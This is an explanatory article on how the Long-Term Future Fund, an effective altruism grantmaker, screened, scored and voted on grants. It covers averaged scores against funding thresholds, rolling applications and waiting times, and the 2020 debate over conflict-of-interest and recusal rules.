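# How the Long-Term Future Fund evaluated and voted on grants

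## The fund and how applications were screened and investigated

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used donations to make mostly small grants to people and projects that might improve humanity's long-term future. It ran from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. Its remit covered global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics, though in its last years it concentrated on AI. Many grantees were individuals, such as graduates retraining for AI safety research or independent researchers who needed several months' living costs. In the year to March 2023, the average grant was about $34,600.

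The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a group of four funds that grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. EA Funds began in 2017 and left CEA in 2020, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), though both remained part of their parent charity, Effective Ventures. The two later agreed to reunite, with a target date of 1 July 2025, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

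The fund managers made the decisions, and most of them had other jobs. When they took questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund: Ask Us Anything!* (2020), there were five, all volunteers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Bergal, who also worked at the large foundation Open Philanthropy, became chair in February 2021 and announced in 2023 that she was stepping down. Caleb Parikh, for some time the only full-time employee of EA Funds, was chair by 2024.

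### From submission to decision

Around the end of 2020, the managers described their procedure in "How does the Long-Term Future Fund choose what grants to make?" Parikh later gave applicants a fuller list of the stages. After a first screening, the chair assigned the application to one fund manager, the principal investigator (PI). The PI investigated it and the other managers voted. The chair then reviewed the PI's evaluation, outside advisers looked at the application, and the chair sent the applicant a decision, subject to a legal review.

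At screening, a reader turned down any application that was clearly too weak or out of scope, as a homeless shelter's would have been. The fund called this a desk rejection, and no manager investigated or voted on the application. Applications that failed at the vote had been investigated and scored by a manager, but their average score fell below the funding threshold.

Figures for the share of LTFF applications rejected at screening range from 40% to under 10%. In about 2021, the managers of the Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund, said they rejected fewer than 5% of applications at this stage, compared with 40% at the LTFF. Some time after September 2023, Parikh wrote that fewer than 10% of applications in the previous 30 days had been "obvious" rejections.

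The fund's payout reports, the public posts that listed its grants, cover some of the years between and give acceptance rates both with and without desk rejections. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported that the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those that survived screening, so it must have desk-rejected about a quarter. For the following eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, counted 159 acceptances out of 825 applications, or 672 excluding desk rejections, which means the fund desk-rejected 153, just under 19%.

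So the share seems to have fallen by roughly half, if the Animal Welfare Fund was right about the LTFF's practice. Parikh's number is harder to compare because it covers a single month, and "obvious" may be a narrower category than "out of scope or clearly below the bar". Another EA Funds staff member thought that spam applications had become more common over time, which would have pushed the share up. Parikh cited the figure to explain why decisions took so long. Applications that nobody could dismiss at a glance needed an investigation, and the LTFF then had more than 100 applications waiting.

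### What the principal investigator did

The PI read the application closely and often interviewed the applicant or sent follow-up questions. The PI might also read the applicant's earlier work, contact references and consult experts in the area. The PI then wrote a short summary of the case and scored the application from −5 to +5. At the Animal Welfare Fund, the lead reviewer also asked a second manager for input before scoring, a step the LTFF's procedure did not include.

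Much of the advice came from people with no formal role. One EA Funds manager guessed that the managers had consulted about three outsiders for each approved grant. Sometimes they consulted nobody, and often more than five people. The choice depended on what was uncertain about each grant. The managers asked everyone they consulted to keep the application confidential.

PIs had no checklist of what to look for. Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong, described his approach in December 2018. Like a venture capitalist, he did not expect to score projects on a rubric. He asked whether, by his own understanding of the world, the applicant was working on something that mattered, and whether the plan would work. He would normally not recommend an able applicant who relied on assumptions he did not share. He made exceptions for people with a record of valuable work who mainly needed more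 slack, and for grants that rewarded good work already done.

Habryka conceded that applicants would find such judgements hard to predict. He thought a rubric would be worse, since applicants would learn to write for it, and he expected to learn more by checking his own predictions against how projects turned out. But this approach made the result depend heavily on which manager received the application. Habryka expected each of his colleagues to describe different criteria.

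Some organisations are hard to investigate because they keep research private, for instance when they fear that publishing it could be dangerous. The fund's managers had no special access to this research. In 2018 they said they judged such organisations on their published research and the quality of their teams, and would ask to see private material only if the decision depended on it.

### Votes, the chair and legal checks

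Once the PI had finished, the other managers could read the application and the PI's notes and add their own scores. By default, EA Funds gave them five days, after which the average score decided the outcome. By 2023, however, most LTFF applications were read by only one fund manager and then by Bergal, the chair, as second reader, according to Bergal. Her review was the safeguard against that manager's blind spots.

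The chair's job had grown too. When Bergal joined in June 2020, the chair was "just a slightly special fund manager" who handed out applications. Three years later, as chair, she was also tracking deadlines, checking evaluations and, in her words, "half-heartedly managing a small team". PIs with less experience at the fund took more of her time per application, and because managers came and went quickly, she often had new ones to supervise. She had begun writing down policies for newcomers, hoping to save time later. When the fund advertised for a full-time chair in late 2023, the duties included making the final decisions.

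Legal review came last because the managers did not formally control the money. The grants in *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2019 grant recommendations* were only recommendations to CEA, which still had to check them. Few grants seem to have failed this check. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a separate fund that LTFF managers run in a very similar way, reviewers who know charity law examine each approved grant, and almost all pass, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*.

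Passing the legal stage could still take a long time. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy advocacy were legally awkward for a charity, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) describes many of them as taking a disproportionate amount of time. According to the same post, these operational limits gradually affected which grants its author was willing to consider. A low failure rate at the legal stage therefore understates how much the law influenced the fund's choices, since some ideas never reached the recommendation stage.

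Applicants did not always learn the reasons for a decision. Requests for feedback had at one time overwhelmed the managers, so they began offering it only when a manager particularly wanted to. Grantees had to file progress reports on how they spent the money. If they asked for a renewal, the managers looked at their past work in detail.

### Small grants and large ones

The managers knew that this was a light process. In the 2020 question session, Habryka said it worked well for small projects, and for established organisations that other evaluators were already examining, because the LTFF could talk to those evaluators. He said it did not work for an organisation that had grown large on LTFF money and that nobody else had assessed. If such an organisation reached a budget of $1 million a year, he did not think the fund could judge its results well enough to justify covering even half of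 that. The fund could hardly have afforded to either, since three grants of $500,000 would have used up almost its whole annual budget.

Gleave, an AI researcher, agreed that the process did not provide "adequate accountability for large grants", but he was more hopeful about fixing it. He thought there were enough suitable people to recruit as managers, and that the obstacle was the effort of coordinating a bigger team. He suggested that the fund could split into two teams, one for small grants and one for large, each with its own way of evaluating, or that EA Funds could open a separate fund for established organisations.

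Habryka did not rule this out, but he preferred that the LTFF act like an early-stage investor, handing successful projects on to other funders and putting any extra effort into finding and judging new ones. Both men accepted that the fund could not yet supervise large grantees, but they disagreed about where it was most useful.

The LTFF grew much larger in the following years by making more small grants. In 2020 it made 34 grants totaling about $1.3 million, an average of roughly $38,000 each. The average was slightly lower in the year to March 2023.

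### From rounds to rolling applications

In 2020 the fund's managers evaluated applications in three rounds a year, three or four months apart, although people had been able to apply at any time since mid-2019. Each round had a fixed timetable. For example, according to *Apply to EA Funds now*, anyone who applied by 7 March 2021 would have a decision by 2 April.

That timetable lasted only until June 2021, when Jonas Vollmer (2021) announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* that the LTFF and its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure would evaluate applications as they came in. The funds aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all within 42, and urgent ones possibly within a few days. Bergal had pushed for the change and thought it was a considerable improvement, because the LTFF could now reach good projects that other funders missed due to closed application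 windows or narrower criteria.

The amount of work then rose steeply.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Money granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Applications that won a grant | 16% | 30% |

The later figure is about 17 new applications a week, for managers who generally each spent 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. Bergal suspected that their hours were falling. Under the old system, a manager with another job could set aside a busy fortnight for each round; in 2018, Habryka had planned for peaks of about 15 hours a week, four times a year. With rolling applications, each case had its own deadline, so managers who had no line manager and whose main work was elsewhere had to put in steady hours all year.

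The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made matters worse, because its founders had been major donors to the same causes. More people applied to the LTFF, and because less money was available across the field, each decision mattered more and took more thought. At least one manager was overwhelmed by the aftermath. Discussion among the managers also dwindled, and Bergal described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

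A former manager who had also sat on the board of Effective Ventures thought part-time managers were the problem. This critic said that managers had little time, training or support but a fair amount of power, and that the fund recruited them from too narrow a circle. The critic would have hired people with more time and less expertise. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* makes the opposing case. The fund relied on people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work it supported, on the theory that full-time grantmakers lose touch with that work and struggle to spot good ideas that are out of fashion.

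Bergal's view was somewhere between the two. She did not think people should do grantmaking part-time alongside a main job, but she also doubted that people doing valuable research should take it on as well, and admitted that this made her a poor recruiter. The remedies she listed included more managers, a full-time chair, a return to rounds, and splitting the fund into independent grantmakers.

### Waiting times and complaints

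Bergal reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023 and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history. The gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited a very long time, and they were the ones who complained. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one described a four-month wait and unanswered emails. Others who had applied to EA Funds reported that evaluators had asked for information already in the application or had sent feedback with obvious errors. Several used the word "disrespectful". A more forgiving grantee had seen "overworked people dealing with a tough legal situation" and objected mainly to the promise of a much faster answer on the application form.

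Some of the delay was deliberate. In 2023, the managers were unsure how much money would come in, so they put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the applications that had cleared the funding threshold. A reader of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* asked whether those applicants knew about the hold. Another reader wrote that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. A fund staff member apologised for missing the emails.

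One critic argued that the fund could not "get it together on a basic level", since its website still promised an answer within eight weeks when the average wait was about two months. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who was by then working nearly full-time, called the criticism very fair and said he had often felt the same about his own work. Parikh thought it unfair because he had heard similar complaints about every comparable funder. A commenter with experience of charity fundraising guessed that about 80% of foundations take longer than two months to answer. Zhang and Parikh agreed that the fund should at least have told applicants what to expect, and in August and September 2023 the staff replaced the remaining promises with aims and warnings.

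Parikh later answered a fresh round of complaints with new figures for all of EA Funds:

| Applications received in the last | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 23 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 20 days |

These numbers look much better than Bergal's, but a critic pointed out that nobody who applied in the last 30 days can have waited longer than 30 days, so the sample leaves out the long waits at issue. The critic suggested using only applications at least three months old and reporting percentiles, along with the share still unanswered. Parikh replied that counting only closed or only open applications shifted the results by no more than ten days, though ten days is large relative to a median of 15 to 20 days.

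He also cited an anonymous feedback form on which applicants rated the process 4.67 out of 5 overall and the evaluation time 4.3, but he did not have the response rate available. These figures are consistent with a process that had become quick for most applicants but remained very slow for a few, and Parikh said that a small number of extreme cases caused most of the harm.

At the end of 2024, the fund returned to grant rounds on a trial basis. According to *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, applicants who met the 15 February 2025 deadline would hear back by 31 March. The fund made the change partly to offer predictable dates and partly to reset its funding threshold as the number of good projects grew and flexible funding became scarcer. Urgent applications could go through a faster track but were less likely to be funded.

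The merger with CEA soon interrupted the work again. EA Funds stopped processing new grant recommendations for June and July 2025. Nicole S and calebp (2025) had warned applicants of this in May, in *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June*. After the pause, according to a notice on the EA Funds website, the LTFF was giving priority to registered American and British charities for operational reasons. Individuals could still apply but would have to wait longer.

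## Scores, averages and the funding threshold

By 2019 the LTFF's managers were scoring applications from −5 to +5, adding up the scores and then arguing about them. Later they averaged the scores instead and compared the average with a set funding threshold.

### The April 2019 round

In April 2019 the managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. According to *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2019 grant recommendations*, they chose these grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion. Habryka explained that the managers put all the applications into a spreadsheet, with a column for each manager and for two advisers, Nick Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer. Everyone first scored the applications mostly on their own, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held a series of video calls to discuss every application that at least one person supported. They agreed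 whom to interview and which references to contact, and discussed the results on the next call.

Scores changed a good deal during the evaluation. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3. That total was not hard to reach, since two votes of +3 would have added up to 6.

Some managers were unhappy with the process, and Habryka thought it encouraged too much decision-making by consensus. Many of the applications with the highest totals were vaguely good ideas in everyone's view, but nobody was necessarily excited about them. For example, an application that six people each scored +1 would total 6, while one that got +4 from two people and −3 from a third would total only 5. Habryka, who compared his own grantmaking to venture capital, thought the second kind of application should rank higher.

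Halfway through the month-long review, the managers therefore tried a system in which each of them proposed how to spend 15% of the budget and, on a separate list, another 45%. Grants on a manager's 15% list went ahead mostly at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The fund then added grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out. If the budget was close to the amount the fund finally recommended, 15% was about $138,000. That was enough for four grants of $30,000, the most common size in that round.

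The two methods produced nearly the same list. Compared with the old method, the new one added one grant and dropped another. The fund used the new list. This was a weak test, though, because the managers had already spent weeks discussing the same applications and revising their votes. The results might have differed more if each manager had drawn up a list before any discussion.

### Averages and thresholds

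By 2023 the rule was simpler: the fund approved a grant if the average of whatever scores its managers had given was above the threshold. Zhang and Parikh gave donors the figures that August in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by the time of the August post. If three managers had given an application scores of 4, 2 and 2, its average of 2.67 would have been enough for a grant in the spring of 2023 but not in August.

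A lukewarm score of 2 helped an application when scores were totaled in 2019, but with averaging it lowers the result if the PI gave a 4. Averaging did not remove the problem that Habryka had described. With a threshold of 2.9, an application that three managers all score at 3 passes, while one with scores of 5, 5 and −2 averages 2.67 and fails.

A threshold also lets a fund decide on each application as it arrives, which suits a fund with rolling applications because it never has a complete batch to rank. A fund that ranks its applications pays for them from the best down until the money runs out, so an applicant's chances depend on who else applied. The disadvantage of a threshold is that the fund can run short of money if it sets the number too low, or have some left over if it sets it too high.

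The LTFF adjusted its funding threshold to fit its income. It would spread an unexpectedly large donation over several months but did not normally save money from one year to the next. If it received a windfall, it planned to seek out more applications and lower the threshold, and if donations fell, it would raise the threshold or refer applicants to other funders. Over a year or so, this had much the same effect as ranking the applications. Zhang and Parikh gave several reasons for the policy: the managers were not experts on how to spread funding over time, they could not invest the money aggressively, and donors had complained about funds that left money unspent.

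In 2023 the fund was short of donations and applications were unusually good. Bergal expected the funding threshold to vary more from then on and to depend more on individual donors.

Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) answered questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. Linch and calebp are the forum names of Zhang and Parikh. Zhang said that in 2021 and 2022 the fund had also tried, to some degree, to match Open Philanthropy's standard. By mid-2023, the LTFF's shortage of cash had pushed its standard well above Open Philanthropy's. Zhang hoped that fundraising would bring the two back into line by about October, and he was not trying to keep the LTFF's standard far higher.

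The last threshold the fund published appears to be 2.9, in August 2023. The fund later returned to grant rounds partly to reset the threshold, but *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* gives no new figure.

### Use by other funds

The managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement itself, said that EA Funds had recently shared each fund's best practices, especially the LTFF's, with all the others. These included voting by score with a threshold instead of ranking grants by expected impact and spending whatever money was available.

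The Animal Welfare Fund used the same scale. Its managers defined +5 as the strongest possible endorsement and −5 as a grant that would do significant harm. They all scored every application unless they had a conflict of interest, and mostly discussed those with averages near their threshold of 2.5. The ARM Fund adopted the LTFF's rule almost word for word, with a threshold "likely set to between 2.5 and 3".

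These scores are not comparable between funds. A 2.5 for a farmed animal campaign and a 2.5 for a machine learning researcher came from different people with different scoring habits.

### What a score meant

In reply to a reader of the August 2023 post, one manager said that a score of zero meant, in principle, that the grant would be equivalent to burning the money. A negative score meant that the project would probably make the world worse, even ignoring its cost. The fund would not knowingly finance such a project however much money it had, which limited how far the threshold could fall.

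Not all managers followed this definition. The one who had explained it said they usually gave a low positive score to a grant that seemed slightly but not worryingly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. If they were sure a grant was worthless, they gave it a zero. This manager could therefore score a possibly harmful project above a certainly useless one, because the score also reflected how sure they were.

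Another manager did give negative scores, but when unsure told colleagues that they would change or delete the vote if others felt strongly. With so few voters, such choices could decide the result. In the following invented case, two managers like an application and a third has doubts:

| What the doubtful manager does | Scores | Average | Result at 2.5 | Result at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes −2 | 4, 3.5, −2 | 1.83 | Fails | Fails |
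| Votes 1 to soften the effect | 4, 3.5, 1 | 2.83 | Passes | Fails |
| Withdraws the vote | 4, 3.5 | 3.75 | Passes | Passes |

The manager's opinion of the project is the same in all three rows. Weighted voting might have dealt with this more openly, by letting an unsure manager's vote count for less. The manager who offered to delete votes thought the fund had briefly tried weighted voting and dropped it, but could not remember why.

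Scores were also imprecise except near the threshold. Zhang and Parikh explained that managers generally tried to judge how likely a grant was to reach the threshold, without explicitly calculating its cost-effectiveness. They took little care over the exact score of a clearly good or clearly bad application, so a 4.5 was not reliably better than a 4. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because managers who score relative to a threshold may score differently once it moves.

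Some managers made explicit estimates. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), Gleave explained a grant of $41,869 to a doctoral student in machine learning, who wanted to free up time for research by paying for things like office equipment and a cleaner. Gleave expected an extra $20,000 a year to buy 2 to 8 more productive hours a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to buy an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time for $50, would weakly favour it at $100, and leaned against it at $200. He might move these figures up or down by a factor of four for a particular candidate.

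Gleave's range therefore extended from a grant that was clearly worth funding to one that probably wasn't. Few grants to individuals allow a better estimate, so the difference between averages of 2.5 and 2.9 must often have been smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

### How many people voted

In September 2023, Zhang said that about two or three people rated each application. Daniel Eth, another manager, added that the number tended to be higher when an application was close to the threshold or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Zhang was presumably counting the chair's check as a rating, since most applications went only to one manager and then the chair.

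When only the PI scored an application, the average was just the PI's score. With two scores, one more could still change the outcome. Suppose the PI gives an application 3.5 and the chair gives it 2. The average is 2.75, which is below the 2.9 threshold. If a third manager happens to read it and also gives it 3.5, the average rises to 3.0 and the application passes.

Whether an application near the threshold passed could also depend on which managers scored it. Eth, for example, thought the fund had made too many biosecurity grants, and he noticed that he scored such applications lower than his colleagues did. Parikh replied that most of those grants dated from when the movement had far more money, and that he would still fund outstanding biosecurity work.

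Zhang listed other applications that divided the managers. Some projects could do a lot of good but also a lot of harm. Sometimes one manager believed a piece of research could help save the world and another thought it useless. Managers also disagreed about how much weight to give an applicant's reputation when none of them found the plan convincing, and about good applicants who asked for unusually high pay. Averaging the scores can settle such disagreements only if managers on both sides vote.

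Concentrating votes on the close cases was a sensible use of scarce time, but it relied on someone, usually the PI, first recognising a case as close. If a PI wrongly scored a good application at 1, it would not have looked like a close case to anyone else.

In earlier years, more managers had voted. In 2021 the fund gave $35,000 to John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher. Four of the six managers gave the application the maximum score, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. Even if the fifth score had been −5, the average would have been 3.0, enough to pass at any threshold the fund is known to have used.

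### The threshold and the budget

The August 2023 post was meant to show donors what their donations would fund. Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score, then added up their costs from the top down to find the total cost at any threshold. At a threshold of 2.5, the fund would have needed roughly $5 million for six months, and at 2.0, roughly $7.5 million. The threshold at the time, 2.9, fell between the $1 million and $5 million budgets. Counting only its reserves and firm promises, the fund had about $1 million.

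Parikh then grouped the applications by the budget at which the fund could first afford them. He and Zhang picked some at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional grants that would not identify anyone. The $5 million group included a $15,000 grant for a team to translate a series of blog posts about the importance of this century into Spanish. The $7.5 million group included $85,000 for a computer science graduate with a doctorate to spend a year on a new area of AI safety research, after an earlier grant for retraining had produced no substantial results.

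Zhang also described a typical application near the threshold. A student or recent graduate of a leading university wants to do independent research, shows some commitment and above-average ability, and has a plan that the managers do not find especially compelling. He thought the median application of this kind would score slightly below 2.5 but just above 2.0. Such an application would have had a good chance of a grant in the summer of 2022, but the fund would probably have rejected it a year later.

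The link between scores and dollars held only for applications from 2023. When its threshold really was 2.0, the fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months, because it had not received enough applications that good. Estimates for the smallest budgets were the least reliable, since they depended on the order of the top-scoring applications, which managers had not tried to rank precisely. Zhang and Parikh also doubted that the fund would operate normally with only $100,000, because many of its managers would probably quit.

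One reader pointed out a flaw in the sampling. Every application in a group had the same chance of selection regardless of grant size, but the fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. A few random picks could easily give donors the impression that most of their money went to small grants. The reader suggested making the chance of selection proportional to grant size, and someone replying for the fund said this made a lot of sense.

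*What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (Linch, October 2023) used the same format for the EA Infrastructure Fund, with budgets from $100,000 to $10 million but no scores. Linch warned that the reasoning behind that fund's past grants was harder to generalise from.

### Cases near the threshold

By November 2023 the LTFF had a better idea of its income, so Parikh and Zhang could describe the applications near the threshold more narrowly. They published ten fictional grants based on applications that the fund had just rejected for lack of money. One was $25,000 for a former academic to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. In an earlier note about what seems to be the same case, Zhang wrote that the managers disagreed about how important this kind of work was, but that their votes ended up very close.

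A reader worried that a list of good but rejected projects would discourage people from applying, and suggested adding some that had narrowly passed. The reply was that these looked much like the rejected ones, because quality no longer dropped sharply around the threshold. If so, the managers turned down many applicants just below the threshold whom they could hardly distinguish from others they funded.

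A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictional grants, this time mixing narrow acceptances with narrow rejections. One was a $25,000 stipend for an expert in international law to finish a book on governing AI. The post did not show which applications had passed. A reader objected that this was what they wanted to know, and was not sure whether an application "at" the threshold would be accepted or rejected.

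The same reader asked whether applicants could have passed by requesting 10–25% less. In response to a similar question in 2023, the fund had said that it offered smaller amounts fairly regularly, but that a 20% cut often made a grant unattractive to people with other options.

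## Conflicts of interest and recusal

The LTFF's managers expected to make a significant share of their grants to people or organisations they already had some relationship with. A relationship was a conflict of interest if it could bias a manager's judgement. The manager could disclose the conflict to colleagues or the public, or recuse themselves, which meant not voting on the application.

Before 2020 the fund handled conflicts of interest informally. A manager with a possible conflict left a comment beside the application in the voting spreadsheet, and colleagues considered whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. Habryka said in 2019 that colleagues had so far always agreed with the manager's own view on whether to withdraw. Managers could normally vote on applicants they had once worked with. When a manager lived with an applicant, the fund usually also sought outside opinions.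 If a conflicted manager's vote had affected the outcome, the public write-up described the manager's connection to the applicant, and sometimes a colleague added a separate assessment.

### The 2020 draft policy

*Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) proposed a written conflict-of-interest policy and invited public criticism. Habryka drafted the policy with other fund managers and CEA staff and posted it on 5 February. It supplemented a general policy that CEA was still drafting for all the funds, which dealt mainly with jobs and money.

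Under CEA's policy, managers could not propose a grant to their own organisation or take part in the decision, except to argue against the grant. An organisation counted as a manager's own if the manager worked or volunteered there, had worked there in the past 12 months, expected to work there soon, sat on its board or had a substantial financial interest in it. It also counted if it employed the manager's partner or a close relative.

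Habryka's draft supplement sorted conflicts of interest from personal ties into three classes. A manager had to disclose the mildest conflicts to the other managers. More serious ones had to be disclosed publicly when the fund recommended the grant. The most serious barred the manager from voting or ruled out the grant, although none of the draft's examples ruled out a grant.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Recusal | Disclosure |
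|---|---|---|
| Current partner, or a former partner until a year after the relationship ended | Yes | To colleagues |
| Close relative | Yes | To colleagues |
| Substantial relationship that ended more than a year ago | No | Public, if the manager votes and the grant goes ahead |
| Housemate | No | Public, if the manager votes and the grant goes ahead |
| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant or depends on them | No | Public, if the manager votes and the grant goes ahead |
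| Close friend, or collaborator on a significant project | No | Yes |
| Manager is assessing the applicant for another job or grant | No | Yes |
| Ordinary friend | No | No |

The draft put rough numbers on some of these terms. A past relationship was substantial if it had lasted more than three dates or two weeks. Close friends were people who had spent about four hours a month together over the past year, alone or in a small group. A significant project had at least $10,000 at stake or had taken more than 50 hours. The draft did not specify whether the fund had to disclose close friendships publicly or managers only had to tell each other about them, but it generally aimed to make all relevant conflicts known when a grant was recommended.

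If a manager's partner worked for an applicant organisation, Habryka's draft allowed the manager to vote, but CEA's policy did not. Habryka intended his draft to add to CEA's policy, not replace it. For housemates, he suggested a cutoff of around seven people, because he had lived in houses with 18 or more and barely known most of them.

An addendum listed further, non-binding reasons to consider disclosure. They included a history of conflict with the applicant, a competing project, a major favour the manager owed, and intense shared experiences such as a week-long silent retreat. A manager might also disclose a tie simply because they expected to find it unusually hard to turn the applicant down.

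Recusals would generally not be public. Habryka also did not plan to write conflict statements for rejected applicants, because the fund did not publish rejections or the names of applicants. He regretted that this left many decisions without accountability. This mattered most when a manager disliked an applicant, because the manager would tend to push for rejection, and then nobody outside the fund would learn of the conflict. One commenter, Michael St Jules, suggested sending rejected applicants a short write-up with any conflict statements, which they could publish if they wished.

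### The case against frequent recusal

Several commenters thought the draft was too lenient. Will Bradshaw wanted managers to recuse themselves from applications by close friends and current collaborators, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Habryka was unsure about close friends, but he thought recusal was a poor tool in general.

He argued that for most applications only one or two managers knew enough about the project to judge it, and that these managers were also the most likely to have ties to the applicant. Because everyone worked part-time, these managers could not pass on everything they knew to their colleagues. If they recused themselves, the fund would either miss good grants or leave the remaining managers to vote without enough information to judge for themselves.

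The commenter Larks thought that when a manager had a conflict of interest, other managers should research the application and decide, partly to avoid favouring people inside the community. Habryka later told Vollmer that often only one manager had the skills to investigate a grant in a reasonable time. But an outside expert with no tie to the applicant could have provided some of the missing knowledge. Habryka and the other managers partly did this by looking for more references when the only strong supporters of a grant had a weak conflict, though they usually still counted those supporters' votes.

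Another way to reduce conflicts would have been to choose managers with fewer ties to applicants. An anonymous commenter suggested choosing people more isolated from the San Francisco Bay Area, but Habryka replied that he was already the only manager living there. He also thought that grantmakers in any field get to know the people they fund. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank supported by Open Philanthropy. He believed that Open Philanthropy staff had worked on projects that grew into the think tank, and that the same staff knew the most about the grants to it.

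Vollmer saw little downside to recusal, since a recused manager could still tell colleagues what they knew, and the colleagues could still vote for the grant. Habryka replied that in his experience recused people stopped arguing for a grant and nobody else argued for it in their place. The managers could spend no more than an hour of joint time on each grant, too little to convey a detailed understanding of a project. Habryka also thought that recusal put projects at a disadvantage for working closely with grantmakers.

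Larks had the opposite worry, that recused managers would keep too much influence. Larks noted that a US Supreme Court justice who steps aside takes no part in the debate, and argued that the policy would achieve nothing if conflicted managers in effect still made the decision. Another commenter proposed a compromise: the recused manager would give an analysis and a recommendation but would not see the final discussion or the votes.

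People also disagreed about whether anyone can judge a friend fairly. The same commenter could not imagine voting objectively on a housemate or a former partner, especially one in desperate need of money. Ben Pace pointed out that chief executives often have close friendships with their senior staff and still fire them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a company that keeps a bad employee eventually loses money, while a grantmaker may never face consequences for funding a friend's poor project.

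Habryka argued from his experience of committees and did not say how many good grants the fund had missed because of recusal. An anonymous commenter agreed that missing such grants would be very bad but thought the fund had a duty to find a way to avoid it. Habryka answered that calling this an obligation did not help him balance the two aims.

### Outside judges and private lives

Habryka raised the idea of a small external board, by default made up of CEA staff, to rule on difficult cases. Hamish Hobbs proposed a lighter process, modelled on the Australian Public Service. Managers would report any tie that a reasonable person might think had influenced them, and a third party would choose a remedy, perhaps in a single email exchange, and keep a private record. HowieL, another commenter, thought that even a board with little time could prevent huge errors, and that organisations without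 market discipline sometimes need extra oversight.

During the discussion, Habryka came to oppose having a board. He had often seen dysfunctional organisations add boards that spread accountability so widely that simple tasks took weeks, and he expected a board to have even less time than the fund. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Hobbs's version, which needs only one person and very little correspondence.

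An anonymous commenter also objected to the plan to publish past relationships. The commenter thought the fund should never do so, because people might decide not to apply, or might reveal private matters to get a grant and regret it later. Habryka thought automatic recusal would put even more pressure on people. Under his draft, a manager could keep an old relationship private by choosing not to vote, but if no other manager understood the project, this would lower the applicant's chance of a grant. Applicants would see the write-up before publication and could ask for changes or for a new vote without the manager concerned.

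Some readers feared that the draft's references to drugs and sexual relationships would put off donors. Habryka defended the detail, saying that more than half of the abuses of power he had seen arise from conflicts of interest came from romantic relationships, and that the organisations' vaguer policies had not addressed them.

### When a conflicted vote decided the result

Suppose four managers give an application scores of 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, and the manager who gave the 5 is a close friend of the applicant. The average is 3.0, enough for a grant at the August 2023 threshold of 2.9. Without the friend's score, the average is 2.33, below even the earlier threshold of 2.5. It is unclear from the scores alone whether recusal improves this decision, because friendship may have inflated the 5, or the friend may be the only manager who understands the work.

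Habryka suggested a compromise in which conflicted votes would count for less, depending on how serious the other managers thought the conflict was. He worried that this rule would be too detailed and would need rewriting whenever the voting system changed. In the invented case, giving the friend's score half its normal weight produces an average of 2.71, which passes a threshold of 2.5 but not one of 2.9. To pass at 2.9, the friend's score would need about 81% of its normal weight.

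The discussion did not resolve what to do when several managers had conflicts at once. An anonymous commenter wanted at least two people to make every decision, and did not want applicants to lose their chance because they knew too many managers. Habryka did not know how to ensure this. He expected that if friendship required recusal, only one manager would very often be left to vote. In the invented case, if both managers who gave a 2.5 were also friends of the applicant, the one remaining score of 2 would decide the outcome.

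### What became of the draft

The fund does not appear to have adopted the draft as Habryka posted it. In a 2020 survey, some donors asked how the fund handled conflicts of interest. *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020) reports that EA Funds was developing a policy and intended to have stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances. Vollmer had become head of EA Funds by then.

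Some kind of policy was in use by the following March. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021) mentioned that members of the appointments committee had recused themselves from some decisions under this policy. When a reader asked whether it was public, Vollmer, who posts as Jonas_, said he hoped to publish it within weeks. The same reader asked again in January 2022, and Vollmer posted an unfinished internal version.

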